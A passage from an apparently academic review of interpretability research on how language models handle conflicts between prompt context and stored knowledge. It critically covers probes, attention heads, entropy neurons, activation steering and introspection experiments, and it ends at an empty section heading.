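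One paper distinguishes *objective conflict*, which exists in the input, from *effective conflict*, which influences a particular step of the reasoning. By the paper's measure, between 78% and 90% of the responses contained at least one effective conflict, depending on the model.

To find these conflicts, GPT-5, a model from OpenAI, divided the completed responses into about 155,000 short claims and labelled each one as supported or as one of three kinds of conflict. Each token received the label of its claim. A probe was then trained to predict a token's label from the activation at that token alone.

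This label mostly identifies mistakes rather than competition between answers. GPT-5 was instructed to label a claim as a conflict between prompt and memory when the model accepted a false statement from the prompt in that claim. Suppose both "Lyon" and "Paris" are active in a model, which then correctly writes "Paris". The claim would count as supported, even though the two answers competed. If the model instead copied "Lyon" from the prompt and "Paris" never became active, the claim would count as a conflict. A probe that learned these labels could therefore detect errors without measuring competition.

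The probe correctly cleared 88.7% of individual tokens without a conflict but missed 46.6% of those with one. These errors matter because conflict tokens are rare, at 4% to 7% of the total on average in each model. If 50 of 1,000 tokens belonged to conflicts, the probe would find about 27 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 107 others, so about four out of five flags would be false.

Tang and colleagues got much better results by taking the highest score within each claim, with AUROCs of 93.2% to 98.8% for a linear probe. However, this method requires the boundaries of each claim, which GPT-5 supplied after the response was complete. For a system that checks each token as the model writes it, the relevant range is 81.7% to 96.9%.

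The probe could also distinguish the three kinds of conflict. When the researchers combined its predictions over a whole response, it detected 100% of the conflicts between prompt and memory in two of the models. But each kind of conflict had its own source of questions and style of prompt, so the probe could have achieved the same result by recognising the prompt style. For example, prompts that conflicted with memory contained a list of false answers, while those with strange pictures included instructions to reason in four fixed steps.

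Accuracy was highest in layers 15 to 22 of the two smaller models and stayed high as late as layer 39 in the largest. Layers 15 to 22 overlap with the layers where probes worked best in Llama3-8B. Since the labels and tasks are so different, the overlap doesn't show that the probes found the same signal.

### Six kinds of disagreement between passages

A model can also receive two passages that disagree with each other. This doesn't require any stored answer, so it isn't a knowledge conflict in the sense used here, but it does provide a way to compare different kinds of conflict. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 5,781 examples of six kinds:

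- *misinformation*, where one source makes a false claim
- *inferential* conflicts, where pieces of evidence or lines of reasoning lead to different conclusions
- *temporal* conflicts, where a claim was true at one time but not at another
- *granularity*, where sources give answers at different levels of detail
- *perspective*, where they express different opinions
- *ambiguity*, where they describe different things with the same name

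For each kind of conflict, they compared prompts that contained it with consistent versions, and trained a separate probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For most kinds, the probes reached an AUROC above 85% in the middle or late layers. The main trends also appeared in GPT-OSS-20B, a larger model from OpenAI.

The depth at which the probes became accurate depended on the type of conflict. Accuracy peaked first for temporal and ambiguity conflicts, which the researchers attribute to explicit clues such as dates. It took more layers to peak for misinformation and inferential conflicts, probably because recognising them requires background knowledge or several steps of reasoning. Accuracy didn't rise steadily for the other two types. For granularity conflicts, it was high in early layers, lower in the middle and high again later, while for perspective conflicts it peaked in the middle.

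Some of these cases don't involve incompatible answers. In one type of granularity conflict, one diagnosis is a broad syndrome and another is the specific infection behind it, and both are correct. Two articles about different people called John Smith don't contradict each other either. If a probe can separate these prompts from consistent ones, its accuracy can't depend on competition between incompatible answers. It might detect only that the passages differ in content.

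Yang and colleagues also examined whether a conflict changes how activations vary between prompts. They calculated how much of the variation lay along the ten directions with the most variation. This share was larger for temporal conflicts than for the consistent versions, so the variation was concentrated in fewer directions. It was smaller for granularity and ambiguity conflicts. They interpret this as evidence that the model processes different kinds of conflict differently.

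That interpretation is plausible, but the six kinds of conflict also come from different sources, which range from medical cases to political news. The activations could still contain a signal shared by all six, which training a separate probe for each kind can't reveal. Training a probe on temporal conflicts and testing it on misinformation would show whether the two share a signal, and the dataset already contains the examples needed.

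### Competition and generality

None of these probes has yet passed the competition test, partly because of their labels. A yes-or-no label is the same for every contradicting passage, but a measure of conflict should rise with the support for both the stored answer and the passage's answer. Researchers could test a probe on fictional biographies by varying how often each fact appears in training and how forcefully the passage contradicts it. If the probe measures competition, its score should be highest when both answers have strong support. If it detects altered text instead, its score should depend little on how often the original fact appeared in training.

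The entropy result from Pham and colleagues is the best evidence here that two answers compete inside a network, because it comes from identical prompts. However, the competition is between two stored facts, not between context and stored knowledge. The rise in entropy is a consequence of that competition and doesn't show that any component measures it.

The evidence for generality is also weak. The strongest result is the transfer from factual questions to code in a few layers of one model, but the reversed labels in a smaller model make it harder to interpret. Pham and colleagues looked for attention heads that contributed in at least half of their conflicts, and found that changing these had less effect than changing heads chosen for each fact. They suspect that different components retrieve different facts and that there is no shared mechanism for conflict, although they acknowledge that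 a better search might find one.

Requiring a conflict signal to transfer completely between tasks would be too strict, since the brain's own conflict signals transfer only partly. But even a partly general signal must keep its meaning across tasks, and accuracies of 80% in one model and 28% in another don't establish that.

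## How the network settles on one answer

A model prints only one answer, even if two are active inside the network. There are two broad explanations for how the network settles on that answer. In a *contest of strengths*, each source adds its support, and the model prints the answer with the larger total. In *controlled resolution*, the network also detects the conflict between the answers, and this changes how much weight each source gets.

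Suppose the passage gives Lyon 6 units of support and the stored fact gives Paris 5 (both numbers are invented). Each answer's score is

score = weight of the source × support from the source

With both weights at 1, Lyon wins by 6 to 5. Under controlled resolution, the conflict might lower the passage's weight to 0.8 and raise the stored fact's weight to 1.2, so Paris would win by 6 to 4.8. In a contest, the conflict doesn't change the weights, though other things may, such as an instruction to trust the passage. The 2001 theory counts such a bias as control, like the colour-naming unit in the Stroop model, but conflict monitoring requires the conflict itself to adjust the bias.

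The printed answer isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart, because the model could also print "Paris" if that answer simply had more support. Researchers have therefore looked for the components that determine which answer the model prints.

### Heads that favour one source

In the experiments on capitals, some attention heads pushed towards the stored answer and others towards the one in the prompt. When Yu and colleagues plotted 20 random examples separately, they found that different heads did this in different examples.

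Researchers nevertheless tried to sort heads by role. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) identified "memory heads", which draw on the model's stored knowledge, and "context heads", which draw on the prompt. The heads were located by path patching, which swaps in a head's output from another prompt and measures the effect on each answer. Pruning either type made the model rely more on the other source. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) traced the competition between recalling a fact and copying a false one from the prompt, and showed that changing the attention to particular positions could shift it.

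Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated that work in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*. A typical prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They found that GPT-2 small could recall only 5,179 of the 10,000 facts in the original study's dataset, so many of the prompts probably involved no real competition. They built a new set of 6,098 prompts about facts the model could recall.

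The researchers then multiplied two heads' attention to the false answer, here "Google", by five, which raised the share of correct answers from 5% to 46%. The paper calls this an ablation, although it strengthens the heads. The change works because these heads lower the score of the word they attend to, so "Apple" can overtake "Google" without any increase in its own score.

This resembles control because the heads hold back a strong tendency to copy, but the experiment does not show that conflict between two answers makes them more active. A head that lowered the score of any repeated word would have the same effect, and would also act on text with no contradiction.

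The intervention was also less general than it first appeared. More than half of the original prompts concerned cars or electronics, and product names such as "Honda Aviator" often contain the answer. On most other subjects, GPT-2 small still gave the false answer more often than the correct one after the intervention. Turning the second sentence into a question raised the share of correct answers to 49.8% without any change to the heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, similar interventions raised the share of correct answers only from 15% to 22%. Dotsinski and colleagues couldn't tell whether that model's heads are less specialised or their method failed to find the specialised ones.

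### Why heads switch roles

In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested whether an attention head keeps its role when the prompt changes. Their ParaConflict dataset presents each false fact either in one sentence or in a coherent paragraph with supporting detail. They zeroed one head at a time in Google's Gemma and measured the change in the probability of the answer given in the prompt. The table shows the four heads whose removal raised that probability most in the one-sentence version.

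| Layer and head removed | Change with one sentence | Change with a paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

When the prompt gave one sentence of context, all four heads worked against the prompt's answer. (The paper calls them context heads, which seems backwards.) Two of them supported that answer when the context was a paragraph. The fact and the question were the same in both versions, so labelling a head by its role in one kind of prompt can be misleading.

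Interventions also interfered with one another. In the paragraph version, the stored answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the most helpful head raised it to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14.

Li and colleagues got around this by running the model twice. They saved the outputs of a few selected heads in the first run, then added scaled copies of them in the second, using positive scaling to strengthen a head and negative scaling to weaken it. Across six kinds of fact, this raised Gemma's correct answers in the paragraph version from 0.2% to 73.4%, close to the 78.1% it achieved without any false statement. A stored answer can therefore be recoverable even when the model almost never gives it, although the intervention may have activated the answer rather than revealed that it was already active.

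A head that changes roles might seem to be adjusting to the conflict. But a contest can produce the same behaviour, as Li and colleagues' mathematical analysis of a tiny transformer shows. It has two layers with one head each, and it has learned both to recall facts and to copy words from the prompt. When a prompt calls for both, the model gives the stored answer if

exp(C₁) × C₃ < exp(C₂) × C₄

Here C₁ sets how strongly the second head attends to the word it could copy, and C₃ sets how strongly it copies that word. C₂ sets how strongly it attends to the subject of the fact, and C₄ sets how strongly it recalls the stored answer. The exponentials come from the softmax in attention.

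Suppose C₁ is 2 and C₃ is 1, so the copying side is 7.4. If C₂ and C₄ are both 1.5, the recall side is 6.7 and the model copies. If C₄ were 1.7, perhaps because the fact was more common in training, the recall side would be 7.6 and the model would give the stored answer. No term in the formula measures conflict. Yet if researchers remove the first head, the second switches to only recalling facts, because its changed input no longer lets it find the word to copy.

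### What tips the balance

If stored facts compete with the prompt, better-learned facts should be harder to override. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found this in all five models it tested when the stored fact was an explicit option alongside the false one. As Llama's certainty about a fact went from low to high, its rate of following the prompt fell from 84.6% to 53.8%. For conflicts between two stored facts, Pham and colleagues tentatively suggest that the answer comes from whichever circuit the prompt activates most strongly.

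This pattern does not hold in every model. Fouilhé and colleagues compared how common a country's name is with how often models gave its memorised capital. The two were clearly related in 17 of 31 models, but not in Qwen3-32B, the largest. Its training data may have mentioned even rare countries often enough for it to learn their capitals well.

These results fit a contest between answers, but they don't rule out control. In the 2001 Stroop model, control favours the ink colour, which changes how much the strength of a word's connection to its response affects the outcome but doesn't eliminate that effect.

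Training after the initial phase can also change how often models favour memorised answers over those in the prompt. Averaged over six kinds of fact, it made the instruction-following versions of Mistral's Ministral-3 give memorised answers 20.9 percentage points more often, but made Qwen3 models give them 12.7 points less often. This change was in the weights before the models received the prompt, so it doesn't require them to detect a conflict.

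Unrelated text can greatly change how often a model follows a false statement. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question. Pythia-2.8B's rate of following the false statement rose from 29% to 93%, while the rate fell by as much as 28 points in some Qwen3 models and 39 points in some Ministral-3 models. Text about plant cells isn't evidence about whether London is the capital of Poland, so it shouldn't have mattered if the models weighed each source by its reliability. The extra text seems instead to change how well the false statement's influence survives.

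Researchers can study conflicts between examples in a prompt with less interference from the model's stored knowledge. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) used two tasks in which models could only guess without examples. In one, the models saw several sums in which an unknown symbol stood for an operation such as addition, and they had to work out the operation and apply it. In the other, they learned invented words from examples.

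One bad example among several good ones reduced accuracy by 16 points on average, and by as much as 58. In Qwen3-4B, 81% of the errors it introduced followed the bad example's rule. Accuracy still fell when good examples outnumbered bad ones by seven to one, and the size of the drop depended on the bad example's position. So the models weren't simply counting examples for each rule.

Probes detected both rules in the early and middle layers, while the logit lens found strong predictions only in the late ones. The researchers call these stages "conflict creation" and "conflict resolution". However, the two measurements used different prompts. In the logit lens test, the model had to give the rule rather than the result of the sum. The lens may also have missed the rules in earlier layers.

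Jiao and colleagues then masked a small number of heads that were sensitive to the bad example, and performance improved by more than 10%. This shows that the heads contribute to the errors, but not that the late layers resolve conflict in the theory's sense. A contest that gives certain positions too much weight would produce the same errors.

### Neurons that change confidence

Some components mainly change how far ahead the winning answer is. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how a few *entropy neurons* in the last MLP do this. Each neuron is one unit of the MLP that multiplies its activation by a fixed list of output weights and adds the result to the residual stream.

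The entropy neurons in the study have unusually large output weights. Training normally penalises large weights, so these neurons probably do something useful. But they have little direct effect on the logits. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, and about a dozen directions in that space contribute almost nothing to the final scoring step. The entropy neurons write almost entirely in those directions.

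Entropy neurons affect the output through layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of the final vector's numbers and divides by their standard deviation just before scoring. When an entropy neuron adds a large amount in a direction that scoring ignores, the standard deviation rises, so the division shrinks the rest of the vector. This moves the logits closer together and makes the probabilities more even.

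In the earlier example, Lyon had a logit of 14 and Paris 13, which gave Lyon a probability of 73%. If entropy neurons doubled the standard deviation, the logits would be 7 and 6.5. Lyon's probability would fall to 62%, assuming the other tokens remained negligible, but Lyon would still be ahead.

To check this mechanism, the researchers fixed each neuron's activation at its average and measured the change in the model's training loss. They then repeated the test with the standard deviation held constant. This removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons.

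They also gave GPT-2 small passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact repeat. Models can predict repeated text very confidently by using *induction heads*. These find the earlier occurrence and copy what came next. One entropy neuron became much more active during the repeat. Holding its activity at the average from before the repeat reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%, so the neuron normally makes the model less confident when it copies. Disabling an induction head lowered the neuron's activity.

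In this case one part of the network responds to a signal from another and adjusts the output. But the signal concerns repeated text, which doesn't have to contradict anything the model has stored. The adjustment also changes confidence in all the candidates together, without favouring either source.

Copying does matter in knowledge conflicts, though. In *Context Copying Modulation* (September 2025), Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues tested whether entropy neurons suppress copying. Each prompt made a false statement, then repeated it without the last word, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". They classified each answer as matching the prompt, the model's stored knowledge, or neither.

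The researchers selected between 0.07% and 0.2% of the neurons in each model's last MLP and replaced each neuron's activation with its average over the dataset. As a control, they did the same to 100 random sets of other neurons, each the same size as the selected set. The table shows the average results for the random sets in brackets.

| Model | Answers that changed category | "Neither" answers that became the prompt's | Stored answers that became the prompt's |
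|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.3% | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1% | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5% | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the prompt. The results support a modest version of this claim, since removing the neurons' normal activity produced more copying than the random controls did. But at most 1% of answers changed category, and in four of the five models, the extra copying came mainly from answers that had matched neither the prompt nor the model's memory. Only Mistral-7B showed a clear shift from stored answers to the prompt's. The results are therefore weak evidence that entropy neurons determine whether a model answers from memory or context.

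The mechanism makes such a role unlikely. The models always printed their most likely token, and dividing every logit by the same positive number can't change which one is highest. Llama's rescaling does only this, so any changed answers must come from the neurons' small direct effects on individual tokens. Some other models add a fixed amount after the rescaling, which could also change the answer when the top tokens are nearly tied.

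The effect also depended heavily on the replacement value. In Llama-3-8B, setting the neurons to their average value changed 0.5% of answers, while setting them to three standard deviations above the average changed 99.5%. An effect this large may mean that the edit disrupted the model's output altogether.

These neurons are in the last layer's MLP, so no later attention uses their output, and they could pass an adjustment on to later steps only through the word the model outputs. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) accordingly describes the evidence about them as evidence about output calibration rather than about how a model represents confidence while it generates an answer.

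### Steering between memory and context

Researchers can shift the choice of source much more effectively by editing the middle layers. Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024) developed a method for this called SPARE in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts an activation vector into a long list of feature values, most of them zero. Each feature has a direction, and the sum of these directions, weighted by the feature values, approximates the original vector. A feature is usually easier to interpret than a single number in the original vector, which may reflect many properties at once.

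SPARE first groups conflicting prompts by whether the model gave the passage's answer or the stored one. It then keeps the features whose values best predict which answer the model gave. Context features are those with higher average values when the model gives the passage's answer, and memory features are those with higher average values when it gives the stored answer.

To steer towards memory, SPARE reduces the context features and raises the memory features:

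amount removed = the smaller of the feature's current and typical values

amount added = typical value − current value, or zero if that is negative

A feature's typical value is its average in the group for which it was selected. If a context feature is at 2 and its typical value is 3, SPARE removes 2. If a memory feature is at 1 and its typical value is 4, SPARE adds 3. It then converts both changes back into directions in the residual stream, multiplies them by a chosen strength, and adds the result at the last position of the prompt. To steer towards the passage, SPARE swaps the roles of the two groups.

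On altered articles, steering Llama3-8B toward its stored answers raised the rate at which it gave them from 26.6% to 47.5%. Steering it toward the passage raised its rate of passage-based answers from 42.7% to 77.7%. The edits covered layers 13 to 16, near where conflict probes were most accurate. *REAL* (2025) later found that layers 5, 11 and 12 were also useful.

SPARE shows that editing activations in these layers can change which source the model follows, but not that the unedited network uses these activations to respond to conflict. The features may, for example, represent how familiar a subject is. Raising such a feature would strengthen the stored answer and change which answer the model gives, without any control mechanism responding to the conflict.

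One of SPARE's tests suggests that the features do more than set how much weight the model gives each source. When the only edit was to remove the unwanted features, the model gave neither answer correctly. If the context features only added weight to the passage, removing them should have left the stored answer available, unless the edit was too strong.

Zhao and colleagues also applied a conflict probe to the edited activations. The probe detected conflicting prompts less well after steering towards memory and better after steering towards the passage, even though the passage contradicted the stored fact just as much in both cases. Either the probe partly detects which source will determine the answer, or the edit changed how strongly the answers competed. Because the signal and the choice of source changed together, this experiment can't show whether one controls the other.

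*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) reports a simpler way to steer models, using a single dimension. The value along this dimension differs depending on whether the model's task is to follow the context or to rely on prior knowledge. Models that were bad at the task didn't show this separation. The dimension is a good candidate for control because its value reflects what the task requires, but conflict monitoring would require conflict between answers to adjust the value too.

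Bae and colleagues steered models using the typical change in activations when a prompt contains conflicting information. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) likewise averages the difference between clean and conflicting prompts, then adds or subtracts that average to make a model follow either source. These directions are closer to a conflict signal than SPARE's features. But a conflicting prompt also contains support for another answer, and the average difference could include that support. Adding the difference would then directly help the passage's answer.

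### Separating a contest from control

Researchers could separate the two explanations by altering the conflict signal while holding the support for each answer fixed, then checking whether the weights of the sources change. If Lyon's support is 6 and Paris's is 5, a stronger signal shouldn't affect the result of a contest. Under controlled resolution, the weights might move from 1 and 1 to 0.8 and 1.2, which would change the answer to Paris.

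Editing only the last position of the prompt would meet part of this requirement, because it would leave the representations of the passage and the country's name at earlier positions unchanged. Researchers would also have to make sure that the edit didn't add support for either answer at the last position. They could then see whether later heads drew more on one source than the other. To test whether any disturbance has this effect, they could make an edit of the same size in a random direction.

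Changing the instructions would be another check. In the 2001 theory, the task sets the direction of control, so a stronger conflict signal should favour the passage when the model is told to answer from the passage, and memory when it is told to use stored knowledge. If the edit only added support for Lyon, it would favour Lyon under both instructions.

It isn't clear that anyone has run this experiment. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) uses a related design to test whether an unedited model relies on signs of a source's authority. It finds directions for authority using prompts in which context and memory agree, so the directions can't just encode which of two competing answers wins. It then takes prompts in which context and memory conflict, and swaps the values along those directions between prompts with high-authority sources and prompts with low-authority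 ones. The values come from the model's own activations, so the test concerns variation that occurs without steering. But authority is a reason to trust a source, and it can be high when nothing conflicts. To test for conflict monitoring, researchers would need to swap the values of a conflict signal instead, between prompts where each answer has the same support.

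## Whether the model reads its own signals

If swapping the values of a conflict signal changes later processing, some part of the network takes that signal as input. A probe can't establish that the network uses the signal, because it only shows that a researcher can extract the signal from the activations.

Suppose one direction in the residual stream represents the support for Lyon and another represents the support for Paris. A flexible probe could learn to multiply the two values, which would give a good measure of conflict, but the probe would be doing the multiplication. The network might only compare the two values and output the answer with the larger one, without computing how strongly the answers compete.

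### Errors in the activations that don't reach the answer

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) tested whether models use information about an error that a probe can detect. They generated 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps, then replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong one. The wrong results included some that were one too high, ten times too large or in the wrong unit. Five open models, including a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons at length, then continued from the wrong result.

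Linear probes separated corrupted from correct contexts with an AUROC above 98% in every model, but the models' text gave almost no sign of a problem. Four of the models gave 258 responses each, and none of those responses contained hedging. When the prompt asked for a confidence score, the scores clustered at the two ends of the scale, and answers with high scores were wrong about as often as answers with low scores.

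It is less clear that the probes detected the error itself. At the last position of the prompt, they were at chance before the first layer, which Goel and colleagues take as evidence that the signal comes from computation. But both versions of a prompt end in the same token, so the probes had to be at chance there. Most of the improvement then came from a single layer. One layer is enough for attention to bring in the digits of an altered number, but it seems very little for checking arithmetic. Probes also detected kinds of error absent from their training, with an AUROC above 91%. They are therefore unlikely to have relied on a separate cue for each kind of error, but they could still have used a cue that several kinds share, such as unusual numbers.

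The same probes scored only 47% to 53% at predicting which errors would spoil the final answer. This is weak evidence that the models did not use the signal, because the probes were trained to give every corrupted problem a high score, not to rank corrupted problems against one another. There were also few spoiled answers to predict, since the models solved only 23% to 31% of the uncorrupted problems. If the 258 responses were split equally among the three conditions, at most about 27 problems per model could count as spoiled.

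Goel and colleagues claim only that the information can be decoded. In one follow-up test, software made the model redo the corrupted step whenever the probe gave a warning. Warnings fell from at least 96% of corrupted problems to between 32% and 39%, but accuracy didn't improve. In another test, the software sampled several continuations and kept the one whose activations looked least like an error. In Llama-3.1-8B, this corrected four answers and made no correct answers wrong.

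In that second test, the software reads the signal. The same is true when software measures semantic entropy and passes uncertain questions to a larger model, as in Mudgal's experiments. In both cases the combined system has a monitor, but the language model doesn't receive the measurement.

The arithmetic experiment concerns error detection more than conflict between answers. A wrong earlier step creates a conflict only if the model also works out the right value, and Goel and colleagues didn't test whether it did.

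### Three views of what counts as a monitor

On a strict view, monitoring needs a distinct process that takes conflict as input. Otherwise, every network whose units inhibit one another would count as monitoring itself, because each unit responds to the activity of the units it competes with. A separate monitor can also fail on its own, for example by signaling conflict when only one answer is active, and researchers could disable it while leaving the answers to compete.

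In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) similarly counts a model's report as introspection only if the model registered something about its own state before putting that state into words. Suppose researchers steer a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about. The model could begin "I am thinking about" and then add "love" only because the steering made that word likely, which would not meet this condition.

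On a *functional* view, any part of a system that responds to conflict and adjusts processing is a monitor, even if the work is spread over many components. The 2001 theory supports this view well. Its monitor is a single unit that Botvinick and colleagues added to existing networks, and it is best understood as a model of a function. If a programmer deleted the unit and wrote the energy formula directly into the rule that updates control, the simulated responses would be the same. There is no obvious reason for training to keep such a function in one place. In macaques, the neurons that process targets and distractors show conflict effects themselves.

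Someone who holds the functional view can still require competition between answers to pass the control and persistence tests before counting it as monitoring. Mutual inhibition alone doesn't pass them.

On a *deflationary* view, entropy and conflict only describe the network's state, as temperature describes a gas. Temperature helps predict a gas's pressure, but no molecule measures it, and the pressure comes from individual collisions. Similarly, high entropy predicts that a model's answers will vary between samples, but the sampler produces this variation by drawing from the probabilities, without computing their entropy. Conflict could predict lower confidence or longer reasoning in the same way, even if later components respond only to "Lyon" and "Paris" separately.

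A thermostat is different because it takes temperature as input and changes the heating, responding the same way whichever molecules are moving fastest. If a network had an equivalent for conflict between answers, it should make the same adjustment when Lyon competes with Paris as when London competes with Warsaw, provided the two contests are equally close and equally strong. Changing the conflict signal without changing the support for either answer should also change the adjustment. Without such evidence, the deflationary view is the simplest explanation for a probe's accuracy.

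### Reporting and controlling activations

In neurofeedback, people see a live measurement of their own brain activity and try to change it. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted this for language models in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*. They recorded a model's activations for sentences describing moral and immoral behaviour, measured how far the activations for each sentence lay along a chosen direction, and turned the result into a label of 0 or 1.

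The prompt gave a model many labeled sentences, without explaining the labels, and asked it to label a new one. Llama-3.1-8B became more accurate as the number of examples increased. It did best when the direction behind the labels separated moral from immoral sentences. Among directions without a clear meaning, it did better on those along which activations varied most. Its accuracy stayed well below that of an ideal observer with full access to the activations, so Li and colleagues conclude that models can report only a small part of what happens inside them.

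In the control task, the experimenters prompted the model to imitate one of the labels. The activations moved in the requested direction when the model wrote its own sentence, but much less when the experimenters supplied the sentence. This suggests that most of the effect came from the words the model chose.

The reporting result also has a simpler explanation. A reader who sees the labelled sentences can work out that 1 means "moral" and label the next sentence from its text, without access to the activations. This explanation is less convincing for directions with no clear meaning, but those directions could still reflect patterns in the text.

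Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, removed the textual clue. Their models had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and received a score from 0 to 100 after each turn. The score came from a probe for a property such as positive sentiment, but the researchers told the models only to maximise it. Positive activations earned a high score in one condition and a low score in another. In a third condition, the score was random.

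If a model could control its activations, they should have become more positive in the first condition and less positive in the second. On the sentiment task, activations in the middle layer drifted towards positive in all three conditions. Across four models and three datasets, some differences were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent.

This shows that the earlier evidence for control could depend on the text. The models may still be able to read their activations, because success also required finding a way to change them by trial and error. A person in a neurofeedback experiment can try different mental strategies, but these models had to write the same words each time. The researchers also turned off random sampling, so only the growing history of scores could produce any variation.

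Models can change their activations while writing a fixed sentence if the prompt tells them which concept to think about. When Lindsey told Claude models to think about aquariums while copying an unrelated sentence, the models represented aquariums more strongly than when told not to think about them. None of these experiments involved two competing answers, so they test self-report and control only in general.

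### Where stated confidence comes from

Models can give useful estimates of their own reliability. Lindsey describes work by Kadavath and colleagues in which larger models assigned fairly well-calibrated probabilities to multiple-choice answers. When a model is well calibrated, answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. But a model could be well calibrated without reading its own uncertainty about the answer. It could learn that it is usually wrong about obscure countries, then express low confidence whenever a question names one.

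Lindsey also describes a case study that makes this plausible, in which a model recognised familiar names through a mechanism that seemed separate from the ones that retrieved facts about them. Confidence based on that mechanism would follow a cue in the question. It could meet the strict view's requirement for a distinct process, but its input would be familiarity instead of conflict.

An experiment by Song and colleagues, which Aoki and colleagues discuss, shows that a model's self-report can depend on surface cues. Song and colleagues asked models to judge their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random their word choices are. Models usually reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after writing a "factual" sentence, whatever the actual setting. A different model could infer the temperature from the same text about as well as the model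 that wrote it.

A better test of confidence could use two of the model copies that Pham and colleagues trained, one given a single university for a fictional person and the other given two universities for the same person. Researchers could ask both copies the same question and compare their stated confidence. Because the wording would be identical, lower confidence in the copy trained on two universities would point to the conflict between the answers. A third copy, trained on neither university, would show whether stated confidence differs between conflict and ignorance.

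### Detecting an injected concept

Lindsey tested self-report by changing a model's activations directly. To get a concept vector for each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model answered a request to talk about the word, then subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then added the vector to the residual stream while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought.

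At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injected concept and named it correctly in about 20% of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before naming the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own earlier mention of the word. Anthropic's publicly released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, which rules out a general bias towards "yes".

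*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how this detection works in Google's Gemma3-27B. Some features in the layers soon after the injection become more active as the disturbance grows. They suppress later "gate" features that otherwise promote the answer "No". Different concepts activate different early features, but these suppress a common set of gates. Naming the concept depends largely on other mechanisms in later layers.

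This circuit is the best candidate here for a monitor in the strict sense, because it converts many kinds of disturbance into a common signal that is used by the part of the network that answers the question. The base model, the version before training as an assistant, lacked the circuit and reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one.

However, the circuit responds to an artificial disturbance, and injecting a "bread" vector doesn't give the model a second answer to a question. An ordinary knowledge conflict may be too weak or too different to affect the gates. The experiment also ends with a "yes" or "no", so it can't show that the signal changes how the model weighs competing information. Researchers could record the same gates while the model reads passages that agree or disagree with its stored facts.

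Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to a conflict between answers. Lindsey asked the model to read a sentence and say what word came to mind, but wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply. When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. If Lindsey had injected the concept of bread before the reply, Opus 4.1 was much more likely to accept the word as its own. Injecting it after the reply or injecting a different word didn't have this effect.

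The model therefore seems to compare the word that appeared with activations from before it appeared. This comparison depends on an earlier intention, whereas conflict in the 2001 theory requires two responses to be active at the same time. The model's comparison is closer to the one that others proposed as the source of the error-related negativity, or to the surprise signal in the PRO model. This effect was strongest slightly past the middle of the network, while detection of injected thoughts was strongest about two thirds of the way through. Lindsey concludes that the two probably involve separate mechanisms, which counts against a single general monitor.

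### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026) looked for internal representations that a model can report. Global workspace theory holds that a small part of the brain's activity becomes widely available for report and deliberate reasoning, while most processing remains inaccessible. The paper argues that language models have something that works similarly.

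Its main tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which finds the concepts a model is "poised to verbalize" by measuring an activation's average causal effect on later outputs across many contexts (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). Dehaene and Naccache place these representations in a band of intermediate layers (*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, 2026).

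The J-lens partly addresses the objection to probes, because it selects representations by their effect on the output. But it averages this effect, so a representation could influence most outputs without influencing the answer to a particular question.

The work also concerns reportable content in general. Finding both Lyon and Paris with the lens would be evidence that two answers were available, but not that the network had measured their competition. Stronger evidence would be a representation of the disagreement itself, such as "contradiction", that appeared whenever two answers competed.

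### Reporting the strength of two rival answers

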